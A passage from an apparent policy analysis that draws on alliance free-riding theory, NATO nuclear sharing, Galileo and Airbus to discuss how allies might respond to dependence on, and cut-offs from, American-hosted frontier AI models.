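Studies that look beyond NATO, or at broader cooperation, find less free-riding. Josh Alley examined 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007, according to PoliSciData's *Free-Riding in Alliances?*. Alley's university summary at the Statecraft Lab (2021) concludes that free-riding based on economic weight is unusual, perhaps because alliance security is only partly a shared good or because members bargain. *Free riding network effects and burden sharing in defense cooperation networks* confirms that states with more defence agreements spend less, but attributes this mostly to efficiency. Two countries that train together or share a depot can buy the same security for less, so their budgets can fall without either one free-riding. Pedersen, Ohrt and Svendsen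 found that small NATO members free-rode between 2009 and 2019, though less than the theory implies, because contributors also received benefits of their own.

Much of this disagreement comes from different definitions. Allies seem to match one another's spending less than one for one, at least in NATO. The claim that the smallest ally always shirks the most has little support outside the early data. For AI, a country's exposure to danger may therefore predict its effort better than its size does.

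Low spending can also be part of a deal. Lanoszka, in *Do Allies Really Free Ride*, argues that Europeans who now look like free-riders had accepted American protection during the Cold War in exchange for not acquiring nuclear weapons. An ally that leaves frontier AI to the Americans at Washington's request would also look like a free-rider in the data.

### What has happened since 2022

For a long time, spending data supported the American complaint that allies were free-riding. The Cato Institute (2023), which is critical of allied spending, calculates that since about 1960 the United States has accounted for about 36% of its and its allies' combined economic output but more than 61% of their combined defence spending.

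The balance has shifted quickly since. European allies and Canada raised their defence spending by 33% in real terms between 2014 and 2022, then by 54% in the three years to 2025, CSIS reports. American spending rose by about 8% over those three years. The European and Canadian share of NATO's total went from 30.3% in 2021 to an expected 42.7% in 2026, according to *Defence Spending* (2026) from the Estonian think tank ICDS. In 2025, the United States accounted for 52% of the allies' output and 60% of their defence spending, according to Airforce Technology (2026). That gap is much smaller than Cato's, although Cato's figure also reflects American allies in Asia.

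The ranking by size has almost reversed. In 2026, Lithuania (5.33%), Estonia (5.11%), Latvia (4.92%) and Poland (4.68%) spend the highest shares of output on defense, according to ICDS. All four border Russia or its ally Belarus. Greece is next at 3.65%, and its long quarrel with Türkiye is the sort of private motive Olson and Zeckhauser had in mind.

The worked example gives two possible explanations for the rise. A greater threat makes defence worth more to everybody, which raises the exponent. Doubts about American help lower s. Either would increase European spending, so the totals alone can't distinguish between them.

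*Contributing to the global public good* (Krüger and Neugart, 2026) compares each ally's spending after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 with that of an artificial comparison country, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to resemble it. Allies that border Russia or Ukraine increased their spending more than their comparisons did, so the threat mattered. The other allies did not cut theirs, although the simplest version of the theory predicts that they would.

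The spending data also show signs of American pressure. In 2025, 28 allies spent more than 2% of output, NATO's old target, but 12 of them only just cleared it, according to ICDS. Twelve governments are unlikely to have each settled on a figure just above 2% by assessing the threat independently. They more likely spent what would satisfy Washington, paying for good standing as much as for defence. Earlier estimates had every member reaching the target, but the revised figures show that three missed it.

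In June 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that America's "annual NATO dues" would depend on other countries meeting their targets. If he meant the US contribution to NATO's common funds, CSIS's figures imply about $0.8 billion a year, or roughly 0.1% of the American defence budget. Such a small usable threat from the large ally is consistent with Olson and Zeckhauser's theory.

None of these figures measures burden-sharing in AI. NATO (2026) defines core defence spending to include equipment and research for the armed forces. The definition excludes university AI clusters and the data centres of American companies, which have paid for most of the compute in the alliance. The broader 1.5% category in the newest pledge covers innovation and network defence, so a government could count some AI spending there, but ICDS notes that the official figures do not track it.

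### Abandonment and entrapment

Models of alliance spending leave out the fears that states have about their allies. The political scientist Glenn Snyder's 1984 article, *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, centres on two of these fears. The first is abandonment, in which an ally leaves the alliance or fails to help when needed. The second is entrapment, in which an ally may drag the state into a conflict over interests the state does not share.

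A state in an alliance may fear that its ally will abandon it or draw it into a war, and reducing one fear usually makes the other worse. Strong support for the ally makes abandonment less likely, but the ally may then take more risks because it believes support is certain. If the state keeps its distance, it is less likely to be drawn into its ally's wars but more likely to be abandoned. The more a state depends on its ally, and the fewer alternatives it has, the more it fears abandonment.

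Fears of both entrapment and abandonment were visible in NATO in the summer of 2026. European governments had stayed out of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, and Janes (2026) reported that at the Ankara summit in July President Trump expressed dissatisfaction with the help they had given. The allies had avoided entrapment, but doing so made their protector less friendly.

In AI, the clearest form of abandonment is a supplier cutting off an ally's access to its models. Entrapment is less obvious. An ally that runs its army on American models may have to adopt American rules on selling chips to China, or its data centres may become targets in a war it did not choose. The supplier also fears entrapment, because an ally could use a powerful model for an attack that draws the supplier into the conflict. That gives Washington a reason to want to be able to cut off access even for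 allies it trusts.

If Snyder is right, a scare over access to frontier AI should push the most dependent allies towards the United States. They would sign its agreements, adopt its export controls and buy more from its companies, and the countries nearest Russia would do so first. Allies with their own AI developers, especially France, would have more room to keep their distance.

### Control of a hub

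The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described a different source of power in their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*. Many global networks grow around a few hubs because new users prefer to connect where most others already are. A state can turn a hub into a weapon if it has jurisdiction over the company that runs the hub, and the agencies and legal powers to use that jurisdiction. It can then monitor what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") or deny others access to it (the "chokepoint effect").

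Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained data from it to trace terrorist money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under pressure from both the United States and the EU. In 2018 the United States wanted Iranian banks disconnected again, and the EU objected. SWIFT suspended several of them because of the threat of American sanctions, even though it is based in the EU.

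Hosted AI meets both conditions. A few American companies run the strongest models, and export-control law gives the US government a tool it can use on short notice. A provider can often see what its customers ask, so an allied intelligence service may care about the panopticon effect as much as the risk of losing access.

The comparison with payment networks is limited because a language model is useful even if nobody else uses it. A payment network is valuable because other banks use it, which makes it very hard to leave. Britain, France and Germany set up a separate channel for trade with Iran in 2019, but it handled only one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023. A ministry that moves to a weaker language model, by contrast, loses only the difference in quality. American leverage in AI should therefore last only as long as the gap in quality does, and be greatest in tasks where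 the newest model matters most, such as finding flaws in software.

Farrell and Newman's account predicts that the leader will use its hub against allies when its law offers a quick way to do it, and that its reach will extend to the company wherever the chips are located. Allies should then start building ways around the hub. Snyder's account predicts that the most dependent allies will instead move closer to Washington after a cut-off, so what each government did in the following months is evidence of which account fits it better.

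## Nuclear sharing in NATO

The United States keeps about 100 nuclear bombs at air bases in Europe, and several allies train their own pilots to drop them. No host country can use one of these bombs unless the American president releases it. This arrangement, called nuclear sharing, dates from the 1950s and provides evidence of how allies behave when one of them holds a capability the others rely on.

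### What the Americans do and what the hosts do

*Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2023) places the US nuclear bombs in Europe at six bases, two in Italy and one each in Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Türkiye. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, by the same team, still puts the total at about 100.

At four of the bases, the host's own aircraft would carry the bombs. Each of these bases holds an estimated 10 to 15 bombs in vaults that sink into the floors of aircraft shelters. An American squadron guards and maintains the bombs and would hand them over on orders from Washington. The host supplies the base, the aircraft and the crews. At the other two bases, Aviano in Italy and Incirlik in Turkey, American aircraft would carry the bombs. The Turkish government does not let the United States keep such aircraft at Incirlik permanently, so they would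 have to fly in first.

NATO owns no nuclear weapons. The United States signs a separate stockpile agreement with each host country, covering storage, custody and release, and the two countries' armed forces also sign a secret technical agreement.

Before a host's aircraft could drop a bomb, five things would have to happen:

1. An ally or a commander proposes using the weapon, and the allied governments give their views. The countries that supply the warhead, the aircraft or the territory carry special weight.
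2. The Nuclear Planning Group, a committee of defence ministers, gives political approval.
3. The American president authorises the release.
4. American personnel unlock the bomb and transfer it to the host's air force.
5. The host government orders its own crew to fly.

The first two steps, consultation and agreement among allies, are the weakest. In the Athens Guidelines of 1962, allies accepted that the chances for consultation in a nuclear crisis would be "extremely limited", and the United States promised only to try to consult them if there was time. Kristensen and colleagues doubt that all the allies could agree to use nuclear weapons unless an enemy had already used them against one of the allies.

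The third and fourth steps are physical. NATO describes American control and custody of the weapons as "absolute". The host can keep its aircraft on the ground at the fifth step, but it can't stop the president from using a different weapon, such as a missile from an American submarine.

American custody of the weapons was once much looser than the agreements implied. In 1960 a congressional committee found that some allies could in practice have launched the weapons on their own, especially weapons loaded on aircraft on alert. President Kennedy paused new deployments, and from 1962 the United States fitted the weapons with electronic locks that need a code. But such locks can be ineffective in practice. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, wrote that for years the unlock code for missiles in American silos was eight zeros.

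### Why the allies wanted more than a promise

The first American warheads arrived in Europe in 1954, when the Soviet Union could do little damage to American cities. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed that Soviet rockets would soon be able to reach them. European governments began to doubt that an American president would risk American cities to defend European ones, a clear example of the fear of abandonment. French President Charles de Gaulle asked Kennedy in 1961 whether the United States would be ready to trade New York for Paris.

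Washington's first answer, in December 1957, was to put warheads on allied soil beside allied launchers. By 1971 it had more than 7,000 nuclear weapons in Europe. This made American involvement in a European war more likely, but it did not give the hosts much influence. In 1962, to help settle the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy secretly agreed to withdraw the American Jupiter missiles stationed in Türkiye under a sharing arrangement, and nobody told the Turkish government.

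The second answer was the Multilateral Force, a fleet that Washington proposed in the early 1960s. Its 25 surface ships would have carried 200 American Polaris missiles, with each crew drawn from several countries so that no single government could take over a ship. West Germany was willing to pay about 40% of the cost, the same share as the United States. An American destroyer sailed with a mixed crew for more than a year to show that such crews could work at sea.

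The Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO fleet of nuclear-armed ships with mixed-nationality crews, faced political obstacles. The United States would have kept a veto over firing, so the other members would have paid for missiles they could not launch without American consent. France refused to join, Britain proposed a different force, and the Soviet Union objected to any West German share in nuclear weapons. President Johnson stopped pressing for the plan in December 1964.

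American and Soviet negotiators working on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty distinguished "hardware" solutions, such as a jointly owned fleet, from "software", meaning consultation, planning and training. In 1966 the Soviet side made clear that it did not object to software, and the American side promised never to give up its veto over launches. The software approach survived as a committee, the Nuclear Planning Group, which NATO founded the same year. According to *Strategic shift* (2026), an article on the defence site Warsight, the United States, Britain, Italy and West Germany at first had permanent seats and other allies rotated through three more. Since 1979 every participating ally has had a place.

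NATO's Nuclear Planning Group gave its members information and a voice in planning. According to the PIR Center (2025), a Russian think tank, a classified annex to one American agreement with the allies promised them data on the numbers, locations, types and yields of weapons available to NATO, and on how the weapons were armed and controlled. The British and German defence ministers also drafted a paper on when NATO might first use short-range nuclear weapons, which led to agreed guidelines in 1969. No member gained a vote that could bind the American president, but West Germany still signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty that year, renouncing a bomb of its own.

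### Britain bought missiles and France built its own

Britain was relying on Skybolt, an American missile under development, for the future of its nuclear force. The United States cancelled Skybolt in 1962, leaving Britain without a successor to its ageing bombers. At Nassau that December, Kennedy agreed to sell Britain Polaris missiles instead. Britain would build the submarines and warheads and assign the force to NATO, but could use it independently when its "supreme national interests" were at stake. Britain has its Trident missiles today under a similar arrangement.

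A British prime minister can order a nuclear launch without an American code. But Britain draws its missiles from a stock it shares with the US Navy, and they return to the United States for servicing. In 2014 the Trident Commission, an independent British inquiry, judged that the force would probably last months rather than years if the United States withdrew all support.

De Gaulle did not want such a tie. He turned down a similar offer of Polaris in January 1963, at the press conference where he vetoed Britain's entry to the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU. The American deal with Britain had given him an argument for the veto. France had tested its first bomb in 1960, and it built its own warheads, aircraft, missiles and submarines. In March 1966 de Gaulle announced that France was leaving NATO's integrated military command. American troops left the country and NATO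 moved its headquarters to Belgium. France remained a party to the treaty and returned to the command in 2009, but it has never joined the Nuclear Planning Group.

| | Nuclear sharing | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the capability? | The United States | Britain, with American missiles | France |
| Who pays? | The United States for the bombs, hosts for aircraft and crews | Mostly Britain | France |
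| Who can stop its use? | The American president; the host for its own aircraft | The prime minister; the United States slowly, by ending support | The French president |
| What happened to cohesion? | Alliance held, with repeated protest over hosting | Closer ties with Washington, resentment in Paris | 43 years outside the command, but still an ally |

### Costs and protests

The hosts' main expense is aircraft. Germany is buying 35 American F-35 fighters for about €10 billion, chiefly to replace the Tornado jets that now carry out the nuclear role. Its base at Büchel holds 10 to 15 bombs, so the aircraft cost between €0.7 billion and €1 billion per bomb. The F-35s can also fly non-nuclear missions, which is the sort of private benefit that makes allies willing to pay.

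Storage is cheap by comparison. NATO spent $384 million over 13 years upgrading storage sites in five countries, according to an American budget document that Kristensen and colleagues cite. The money came from common funds, so many allies that host no bombs also contributed.

The largest protests concerned weapons that the host countries did not operate. In December 1979 NATO decided to base 572 new American missiles in five European countries while offering Moscow talks on limiting them. Hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated in Bonn, The Hague and other cities between 1981 and 1983. The host governments mostly went ahead with the deployment, and in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all missiles of this type.

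In Britain, part of the quarrel was over control. Many people, including some supporters of the missiles, wanted a British key that could physically block a launch. The Thatcher government replied that Britain would have had to buy the missiles to get one. It relied instead on an old understanding with the United States that any use of the bases would be a joint decision, which it considered sufficient.

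Opposition later became quieter but did not disappear. In January 2020 the Belgian parliament rejected a call to remove the American bombs by 74 votes to 66. In Germany, two of the three parties that formed a government in 2021 had campaigned for removal, yet the coalition agreement kept the bombs. Kristensen and colleagues report that the debate largely stopped after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The terms of the arrangement had not changed, so a host's resentment seems to depend heavily on how threatened it feels.

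Some allies have also given up their nuclear role without leaving NATO. Canada's forces in Europe did so in 1984, and Greece did so in 2001 when it retired its last suitable strike aircraft, according to the Oxford Research Group. Norway and Denmark have never accepted nuclear weapons on their soil in peacetime. This freedom to refuse probably helped cohesion, because governments whose voters opposed the weapons could opt out without breaking with the alliance.

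### Did sharing reassure allies and prevent new bombs?

The evidence for the value of American security guarantees is stronger than the evidence for the value of stationing American nuclear weapons on allied territory. Philippe Bleek and Eric Lorber's 2014 study *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* found that states with a guarantee from a nuclear power were less likely to seek nuclear weapons of their own. Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser's *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, also from 2014, found that between 1950 and 2000 a formal defence pact with a nuclear power made attacks on an ally less likely, but that also stationing nuclear weapons on the ally's territory made no measurable difference.

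Neither result comes from an experiment. Washington put its weapons where it expected trouble, which would make them look less effective than they were. Fuhrmann and Sechser also measured only the deterrence of enemies, not the reassurance of allies. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026) makes the stronger claim that guarantees and sharing together were crucial in dissuading Cold War allies from building their own bombs. West Germany is the best case for this, but it also had to consider its treaty commitments, the occupying powers and a hostile Soviet Union.

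South Korea gives a partial comparison. The United States removed its nuclear weapons from the country in 1991 but still promised to protect it. In a poll published in 2022, 71% of South Koreans favoured their country having its own nuclear weapons and 56% favoured the return of American ones. North Korea's growing arsenal explains much of this support. Washington responded in 2023 with a new Nuclear Consultative Group, again offering a nervous ally consultation while keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons for itself.

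### The moves of 2025 and 2026

European governments have recently begun to treat the American promise as less certain. In 2025, German chancellor Friedrich Merz and Polish prime minister Donald Tusk both publicly asked whether they could still rely on it (Carnegie Endowment, *Proliferation News 12/11/2025*, 2025). Merz has ruled out a German bomb. In February 2026, he suggested examining whether French and British weapons could have the same standing as the American umbrella (Ruitenberg, *Germany won't build nukes but could flash French, UK weapons*, 2026).

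President Emmanuel Macron made the largest offer on 2 March 2026, in a speech at the Île Longue submarine base. He ordered an increase in French warheads and announced "forward deterrence", under which partners could join French nuclear exercises, support them with conventional forces and host French strategic aircraft for limited periods. He named eight partners, including Britain, Germany and Poland. According to RTL's *Dissuasion nucléaire avancée* (2026), the list had grown to ten by September, when Finland joined. Höller (2026) reported in *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence 'vanguard' in Europe* that a nuclear-capable French Rafale has since spent time at the German base of Nörvenich. In October the Dutch and French governments held the first meeting of a joint nuclear steering group.

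The French terms are more restrictive than the American ones. Macron excluded any sharing of the final decision, its planning or its execution, and he offered no guarantee in the strict sense. By contrast, NATO countries that host American weapons help plan the mission and fly the aircraft. Ten countries still joined the French arrangement, and they seem to value having a second nuclear power with some stake in their defence, even without a say in its decisions.

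The French scheme has not replaced NATO's nuclear sharing. The Center for Security Studies' *Europe's Changing Nuclear Landscape* (2026) judges that the scheme will succeed only if NATO's existing arrangements continue. It also depends on French voters, who choose a new president in 2027. *Macron's Nuclear Gamble* (Jaques-Apke and Wojtowicz, 2026) focuses on this dependence.

Britain plans to buy at least 12 F-35A fighters and rejoin NATO's nuclear air mission, according to El Español's *Reino Unido recupera el 'brazo nuclear' de la RAF* (2026). The aircraft would carry American bombs, so Britain would need the US president to release them, which it does not need for its submarines' weapons. Wyn Bowen argues in a paper for the think tank Policy Exchange, *The UK's return to 'the sub-strategic nuclear game'*, that Britain should instead have a second nuclear system of its own.

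Poland is pursuing both the French and the American options. It joined the French talks, and in June 2026 The Aviationist relayed a Financial Times report that Polish and Baltic officials were discussing a larger American nuclear presence. The analyst William Alberque pointed out that, according to the Financial Times, no agreement on new hosts was imminent. The most exposed allies were therefore moving closer to Washington, as Snyder's theory predicts, but at least one of them, Poland, was also hedging through the French talks.

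### How far the comparison with AI holds

Custody works similarly in nuclear sharing and hosted AI. A company that sells hosted access keeps the weights, as the American squadron keeps the bombs, and either can refuse at the last moment. The two-key system is a poor fit for an ally that depends on AI. It lets either government prevent a weapon's use but lets neither compel it, which suits a bomb that everybody hopes will never be used. An ally that runs its tax office or cyber defences on an American model fears losing the service, and a second key would only let the ally stop it too.

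Britain's missiles are a closer parallel to what such an ally would want. The equivalent would be a copy of the model on the ally's own chips, under its own command, with the American owner providing updates. If the owner withdrew support, the ally would feel the effects over months, whereas the June 2026 cut-off took effect within hours. However, bombs are easier to count than copies of a file, so Washington would have more reason to refuse such a sale. Later proposals for joint custody of weights are meant to address this problem.

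Allies can also consult each other about AI, but more narrowly. Ministers can discuss whether to use a nuclear weapon because the question would arise once, if ever, but they can't discuss each use of an AI model when people use them millions of times a day. A planning group for AI could still agree on general rules, as NATO's ministers did in 1969. These might cover how much notice an ally receives before a cut-off, or whose objections carry special weight. A right to be consulted would have helped in June 2026, when a few days' notice would have let ministries move their work elsewhere.

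Allies also find it easier to depend on another country for nuclear weapons because the weapons are rarely used. When the United States withdrew thousands of nuclear weapons from Europe in the early 1990s, some allied units lost a mission, but hospitals and ministries kept working. People who use AI every day would notice its withdrawal immediately. The history of nuclear sharing may therefore understate how much allies would resent losing access to AI and how quickly they would look for another supplier.

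*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) raises three objections to the nuclear analogy. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, it has no scarce input like plutonium that governments can control, and its value rises gradually with quality, while even a crude bomb transforms a country's position. The paper argues against treaties to keep AI from spreading, so the second objection matters less for an owner that only wants to deny an ally access to its own model.

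Their third objection is more serious. France can deter a much larger power with a small nuclear arsenal, and Macron said that deterrence does not require symmetry. A small, older AI model does not give its owner comparable leverage over a rival with the newest one. An independent European model would therefore do more to keep public services running than to match American power.

The American government can make promises about its nuclear bombs because it owns them, but private companies own the AI models. If Washington promised not to order a cut-off, a company could still stop selling to allies or raise its prices. Any AI version of the Nuclear Planning Group would also need the companies' agreement.

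It would also have to work faster. NATO's group took about three years to produce its first guidelines, for a type of bomb in service since the 1960s. If AI computing capacity keeps doubling every nine months, as Epoch AI estimates, it would grow sixteenfold in that time, and the models discussed at the first meeting would be long out of use.

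## Galileo and Airbus, built by allies to end a dependence

European governments jointly built a second supplier in satellite navigation and in airliners, which they never did with nuclear weapons. Galileo, the EU's navigation system, began its services in 2016, about eight years late. Airbus took 33 years to deliver more airliners than Boeing in a single year. A newer joint project to build a fighter aircraft collapsed in June 2026 before producing an aircraft.

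### A free signal under American military control

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a set of American satellites that broadcast precise time signals. A receiver uses signals from at least four of them to calculate its position. The US armed forces run the system, and anyone can use its open signal for free.

Until May 2000, the US military deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal under a policy called selective availability. The added errors could put a civilian receiver off by about 100 metres, while American and allied forces used an accurate encrypted signal. When President Clinton ended the practice, typical errors fell to 20 metres or less. He said American forces could now deny the signal in a single region instead. European airlines and power grids were coming to rely on a service that the US military could still withdraw.

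The European Commission had been working on an alternative to GPS since 1994. The European Court of Auditors, in *The Management of the Galileo Programme's Development and Validation Phase* (2009), lists three motives: an independent capability, an expected profit, and a wish to own the most advanced system available. The expected profit was the weakest of the three, because Galileo's basic signal would be free, like that of GPS, and the Commission was counting on businesses to pay for better ones. Galileo would also carry the Public Regulated Service, an encrypted signal for police, emergency services and armed forces.

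### Washington's objections and the 2004 agreement

In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy secretary of defence, wrote to European defence ministers that Galileo's planned signals could interfere with military GPS in a crisis. The State Department said in March 2002 that it saw "no compelling need for Galileo". President Jacques Chirac of France had already warned that Europe would become a vassal without it, and EU transport ministers approved the development phase that March.

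The technical dispute was over the M-code, a new encrypted GPS signal for American and allied forces, because Galileo's secure signal would have used some of the same frequencies. AIN's *Agreement on Galileo seen as enhancing GPS* (2007) explains that in a war the Pentagon would want to jam civilian GPS and all of Galileo's signals so that an enemy could use neither. If the frequencies overlapped, it would jam its own forces too.

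The overlap therefore protected Galileo, but the Europeans gave it up by moving their signals to either side of the M-code. American forces can now jam Galileo around a battlefield without losing military GPS. In return, Washington accepted the project. By January 2004 the U.S. State Department (2004) was describing "independent, cooperative systems" as a historic opportunity. The two sides settled most of the principles in February, including a common structure for their open signals, according to the *Joint Statement between the European Commission (EC) and the United States* (2004). The full agreement, signed on 26 June 2004, also bound each side to consult the other before effectively requiring the use of any one civilian system, as the Office of Space Commerce's *GPS-Galileo Agreement* sets out.

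Washington changed its position before Europe had launched any Galileo satellites. European governments had committed money to the project, and the United States could no longer expect it to collapse if it refused to cooperate.

### What Galileo cost and why it was late

| | Plan of November 2000 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Development phase | €1.1 billion, 2001 to 2005 | €2.1 billion by the 2008 estimate |
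| Total up to full deployment | €3.3 billion, of which €1.8 billion public | €5.6 billion by the later estimate, all public |
| Start of services | 2008 | December 2016 |

Common estimates put spending by 2020 at around €10 billion, which includes some running costs that the first plan counted separately.

The original plan for Galileo was a public-private partnership in which companies would pay at least two-thirds of the cost of deployment and earn it back from users. Two groups of companies competed for the contract until 2005, when they proposed to merge and the public body in charge agreed. The contract talks stalled in early 2007 because no company wanted to take on the risks. Nobody could predict sales when GPS was free, the contractor would have been responsible for satellites that others had designed, and no insurance model existed for accidents caused by a faulty signal. The EU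 then took over the whole cost.

National rivalry caused much of the delay. Governments spent 15 months longer than planned negotiating over military use and private funding. Members of the European Space Agency (ESA), which developed the satellites, then argued until May 2003 about how much work their own industries would get. The European Court of Auditors reports that the late start added €142 million in costs.

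In the second half of 2005, several governments blocked the programme again over who would join the merged consortium and where the control centres and headquarters would go. A mediator settled the dispute that December. Engineers had planned one working control centre and one back-up, but Germany and Italy each got a full centre, and the partners agreed to add facilities elsewhere. The dispute delayed the programme by four and a half months and cost €103 million.

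The way Europe placed the development contracts was worse for the budget. Leading European space companies had formed a joint venture in 2000, and governments agreed where its headquarters would be and who got which work. ESA had nobody else to hire, and its own reports blamed some of the delay on a choice of subcontractors driven by "self-imposed industrial distribution constraints rather than cost and schedule efficiency". ESA took over as main contractor in December 2007, and it put the cost of the new industrial arrangement at €350 million.

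Some overruns had causes other than national quotas. The first budget had no reserve, though space programmes usually need one of 10% to 40%. Security requirements arrived in 2004, long after the design had begun, and led to about 1,000 change requests.

Galileo did not end every dependence. ESA launched many of the satellites on Russian Soyuz rockets until Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. When Europe's Ariane 6 rocket was delayed, the EU paid the American company SpaceX to launch four satellites in 2024.

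### Britain loses the secure signal

Britain had paid about £1.2 billion towards Galileo, and a British company built the navigation equipment for many of the satellites. After the 2016 vote to leave the EU, the Commission applied a 2011 rule, adopted while Britain was a member, that requires non-members to have a special agreement to use the Public Regulated Service. The Commission also barred British firms from the most sensitive contracts. A back-up security centre planned for Swanwick, in southern England, went to Spain instead.

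Prime Minister Theresa May announced in late 2018 that Britain would stop seeking access and look into building its own system, at an estimated cost of £3 billion to £5 billion. Her successor's government dropped the idea in 2020 after spending about £60 million on studies. British phones still receive Galileo's open signal, and British forces still have the encrypted GPS signal from the United States.

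European governments built Galileo so that nobody could cut them off, but it also let them exclude Britain, which had helped pay for it. The EU had good legal grounds, and Britain had chosen to leave. But Britain remained in NATO with 21 of the EU's 27 remaining members (23 since Finland and Sweden joined), so an EU system with a military purpose divided NATO. British ministers resented the exclusion at the time, but there is little sign that it reduced Britain's contribution to European defence.

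### Airbus and the division of work

In the late 1960s, American companies built most of the airliners flying outside the communist countries. No European manufacturer had enough home customers to spread the cost of developing a large new aircraft. France and West Germany agreed in 1969 to build one together, the A300, and in December 1970 they set up Airbus Industrie to sell it.

Airbus began as a consortium of separate national companies, each of which built part of the aircraft and owned a share of the consortium. The French made the cockpit and part of the central fuselage, the Germans most of the rest of the fuselage, the Dutch the moving parts of the wing, and the Spanish the horizontal tail. Transport planes carried the pieces to Toulouse, where the French assembled the aircraft. Because each partner sold parts to a business it partly owned, it did better if its own parts were expensive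 and everyone else's were cheap.

Britain helped found the project, but its government left in 1969. It doubted the A300 would sell, and Rolls-Royce had turned to an engine for an American airliner. Britain's Hawker Siddeley stayed on as a subcontractor, designing and building the wings with its own money and West German help. Britain came back in 1979, when the state-owned British Aerospace took a 20% share. It could rejoin because the partners still needed British wings, whereas they did not need Britain in the same way for the secure Galileo signal.

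Governments paid much of the development cost through repayable launch aid. A state lends money for a new model, and the manufacturer repays it through a charge on each aircraft sold. If the model fails, the manufacturer may never repay the full amount, so taxpayers carry part of the risk.

The allies behind Airbus had to be patient. Airbus won no orders for well over a year from late 1975, and unsold aircraft stood on the tarmac in Toulouse. The breakthrough came in 1977, when the American carrier Eastern Air Lines took four A300s on trial. It bought 23 the next year. The A300 had only two engines, which made it cheaper to run on medium routes, and no American manufacturer then offered a twin-engine wide-body. Airbus first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003.

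By then the partners had turned the consortium into a single company, but the national divisions remained. Its parent company had two chief executives and two chairmen, one French and one German in each post. Hamburg had won its own final assembly line in the 1990s, though Toulouse already had one.

The A380, which has some 500 kilometres of wiring, showed the problems this could cause. Engineers in Hamburg and Toulouse used different versions of the same design software. When fuselage sections from Hamburg reached Toulouse in 2006, the wiring was too short to connect, and workers had to rip it out and fit it by hand. The first airline got its aircraft about a year and a half late, later customers waited longer, and the parent company expected to lose about €4.8 billion in profit by 2010. The company then abolished the double leadership.

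### The subsidy dispute

The United States complained for decades about launch aid to Airbus. In 1992 it and the European Community agreed to cap direct government support at a third of a new model's development cost and to cap indirect support as well. Douglas Irwin and Nina Pavcnik's 2004 study *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited* found that aircraft prices rose by about 3.7% after the agreement, which suggests that subsidies had been saving airlines money, including American ones.

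Washington withdrew from the agreement in October 2004 and took the EU to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the EU filed its own case the same day. The Americans argued that launch aid was cheaper than any bank loan and let Airbus build aircraft it could not otherwise have afforded. The EU argued that Boeing received as much help through military and space research contracts and state tax breaks. WTO judges found that both sides had broken the rules.

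In 2019 the WTO let the United States impose tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year, the WTO's largest such award. The American tariffs covered aircraft but also Scotch whisky, French wine and cheese. In 2020 the EU won the right to impose tariffs on $4 billion of American goods. In June 2021 the two sides suspended the tariffs for five years, partly to focus on competition from China.

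### What guaranteed return bought

Under ESA's formal rule of fair return, a country that pays into a programme is guaranteed contracts of about the same value for its own firms. Airbus had no such formula, but its partners negotiated shares of the work with a similar result. In the joint-product model of alliance spending, small members contribute only if they get a benefit they don't have to share, and fair return gives them one.

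The small ally in the earlier worked example has an income of 20, and its partner makes an effort of 10. Suppose a fifth of that effort benefits the small ally. It then contributes only 0.2. Now suppose all its money comes back as contracts, and its government values each euro of those contracts at 30 cents, on top of the shared good, for the jobs and skills. A unit of the good now costs it p = 0.7 instead of 1, and its best choice becomes

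q = 0.1·W/p − 0.9·s·r = 2/0.7 − 1.8 ≈ 1.06

This is five times as much. But spreading contracts by nationality also makes the good more expensive. If it raises the cost by 20%, p rises from 0.7 to 0.84 and the ally contributes about 0.58 units, still nearly three times the original figure. The gain vanishes once the extra cost reaches about 43%, because p is then 0.7 × 1.43, or about 1.

In Galileo's development phase, the siting quarrel and the new industrial arrangement together cost about €453 million, or 41% of the original budget. On this rough comparison, the rule was worthwhile only if governments valued each euro of domestic contracts at 29 cents or more. The rule's true cost was probably lower, since part of the €350 million spent on the new arrangement went on repairing poor management. The estimate also leaves out the partner's higher bill.

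The model leaves out commitment over time. ESA's rules let a member withdraw from Galileo's development only if the cost overrun passed 20%, and governments with factories at stake had their own reasons to stay. The programme survived the collapse of its business plan, and no government withdrew over cost. France and West Germany also kept paying for Airbus while its aircraft went unsold.

The rule also fits some work badly. ESA could apply it to only half of Galileo's development budget, and the European Court of Auditors doubted that this was workable when engineers managed the work as a whole. The four countries that built the Eurofighter Typhoon each assemble their own, so there are four final assembly lines instead of one. CERN, Europe's particle-physics laboratory, uses a different funding rule.

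### The joint fighter that failed

France and Germany launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017, and Spain joined later. It was to include a new fighter, drones to fly beside it, and a "combat cloud" network linking aircraft with other forces. DW put its cost at more than €100 billion. Chatham House's *The FCAS fighter jet looks like it's dead* (2026) describes it as partly an answer to the American F-35.

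The project began as a political gesture when both governments had small defence budgets and wanted better relations, according to *FCAS*, an analysis the British defence think tank RUSI wrote shortly before the project ended. France's Dassault led work on the fighter, while Airbus represented Germany and Spain. In 2022 top government leaders had to intervene before the companies could agree on how to divide the work and on access to one another's designs. In 2025 neither company submitted the bid for the next phase. Leaders missed a Christmas deadline, and further talks failed in February and April 2026.

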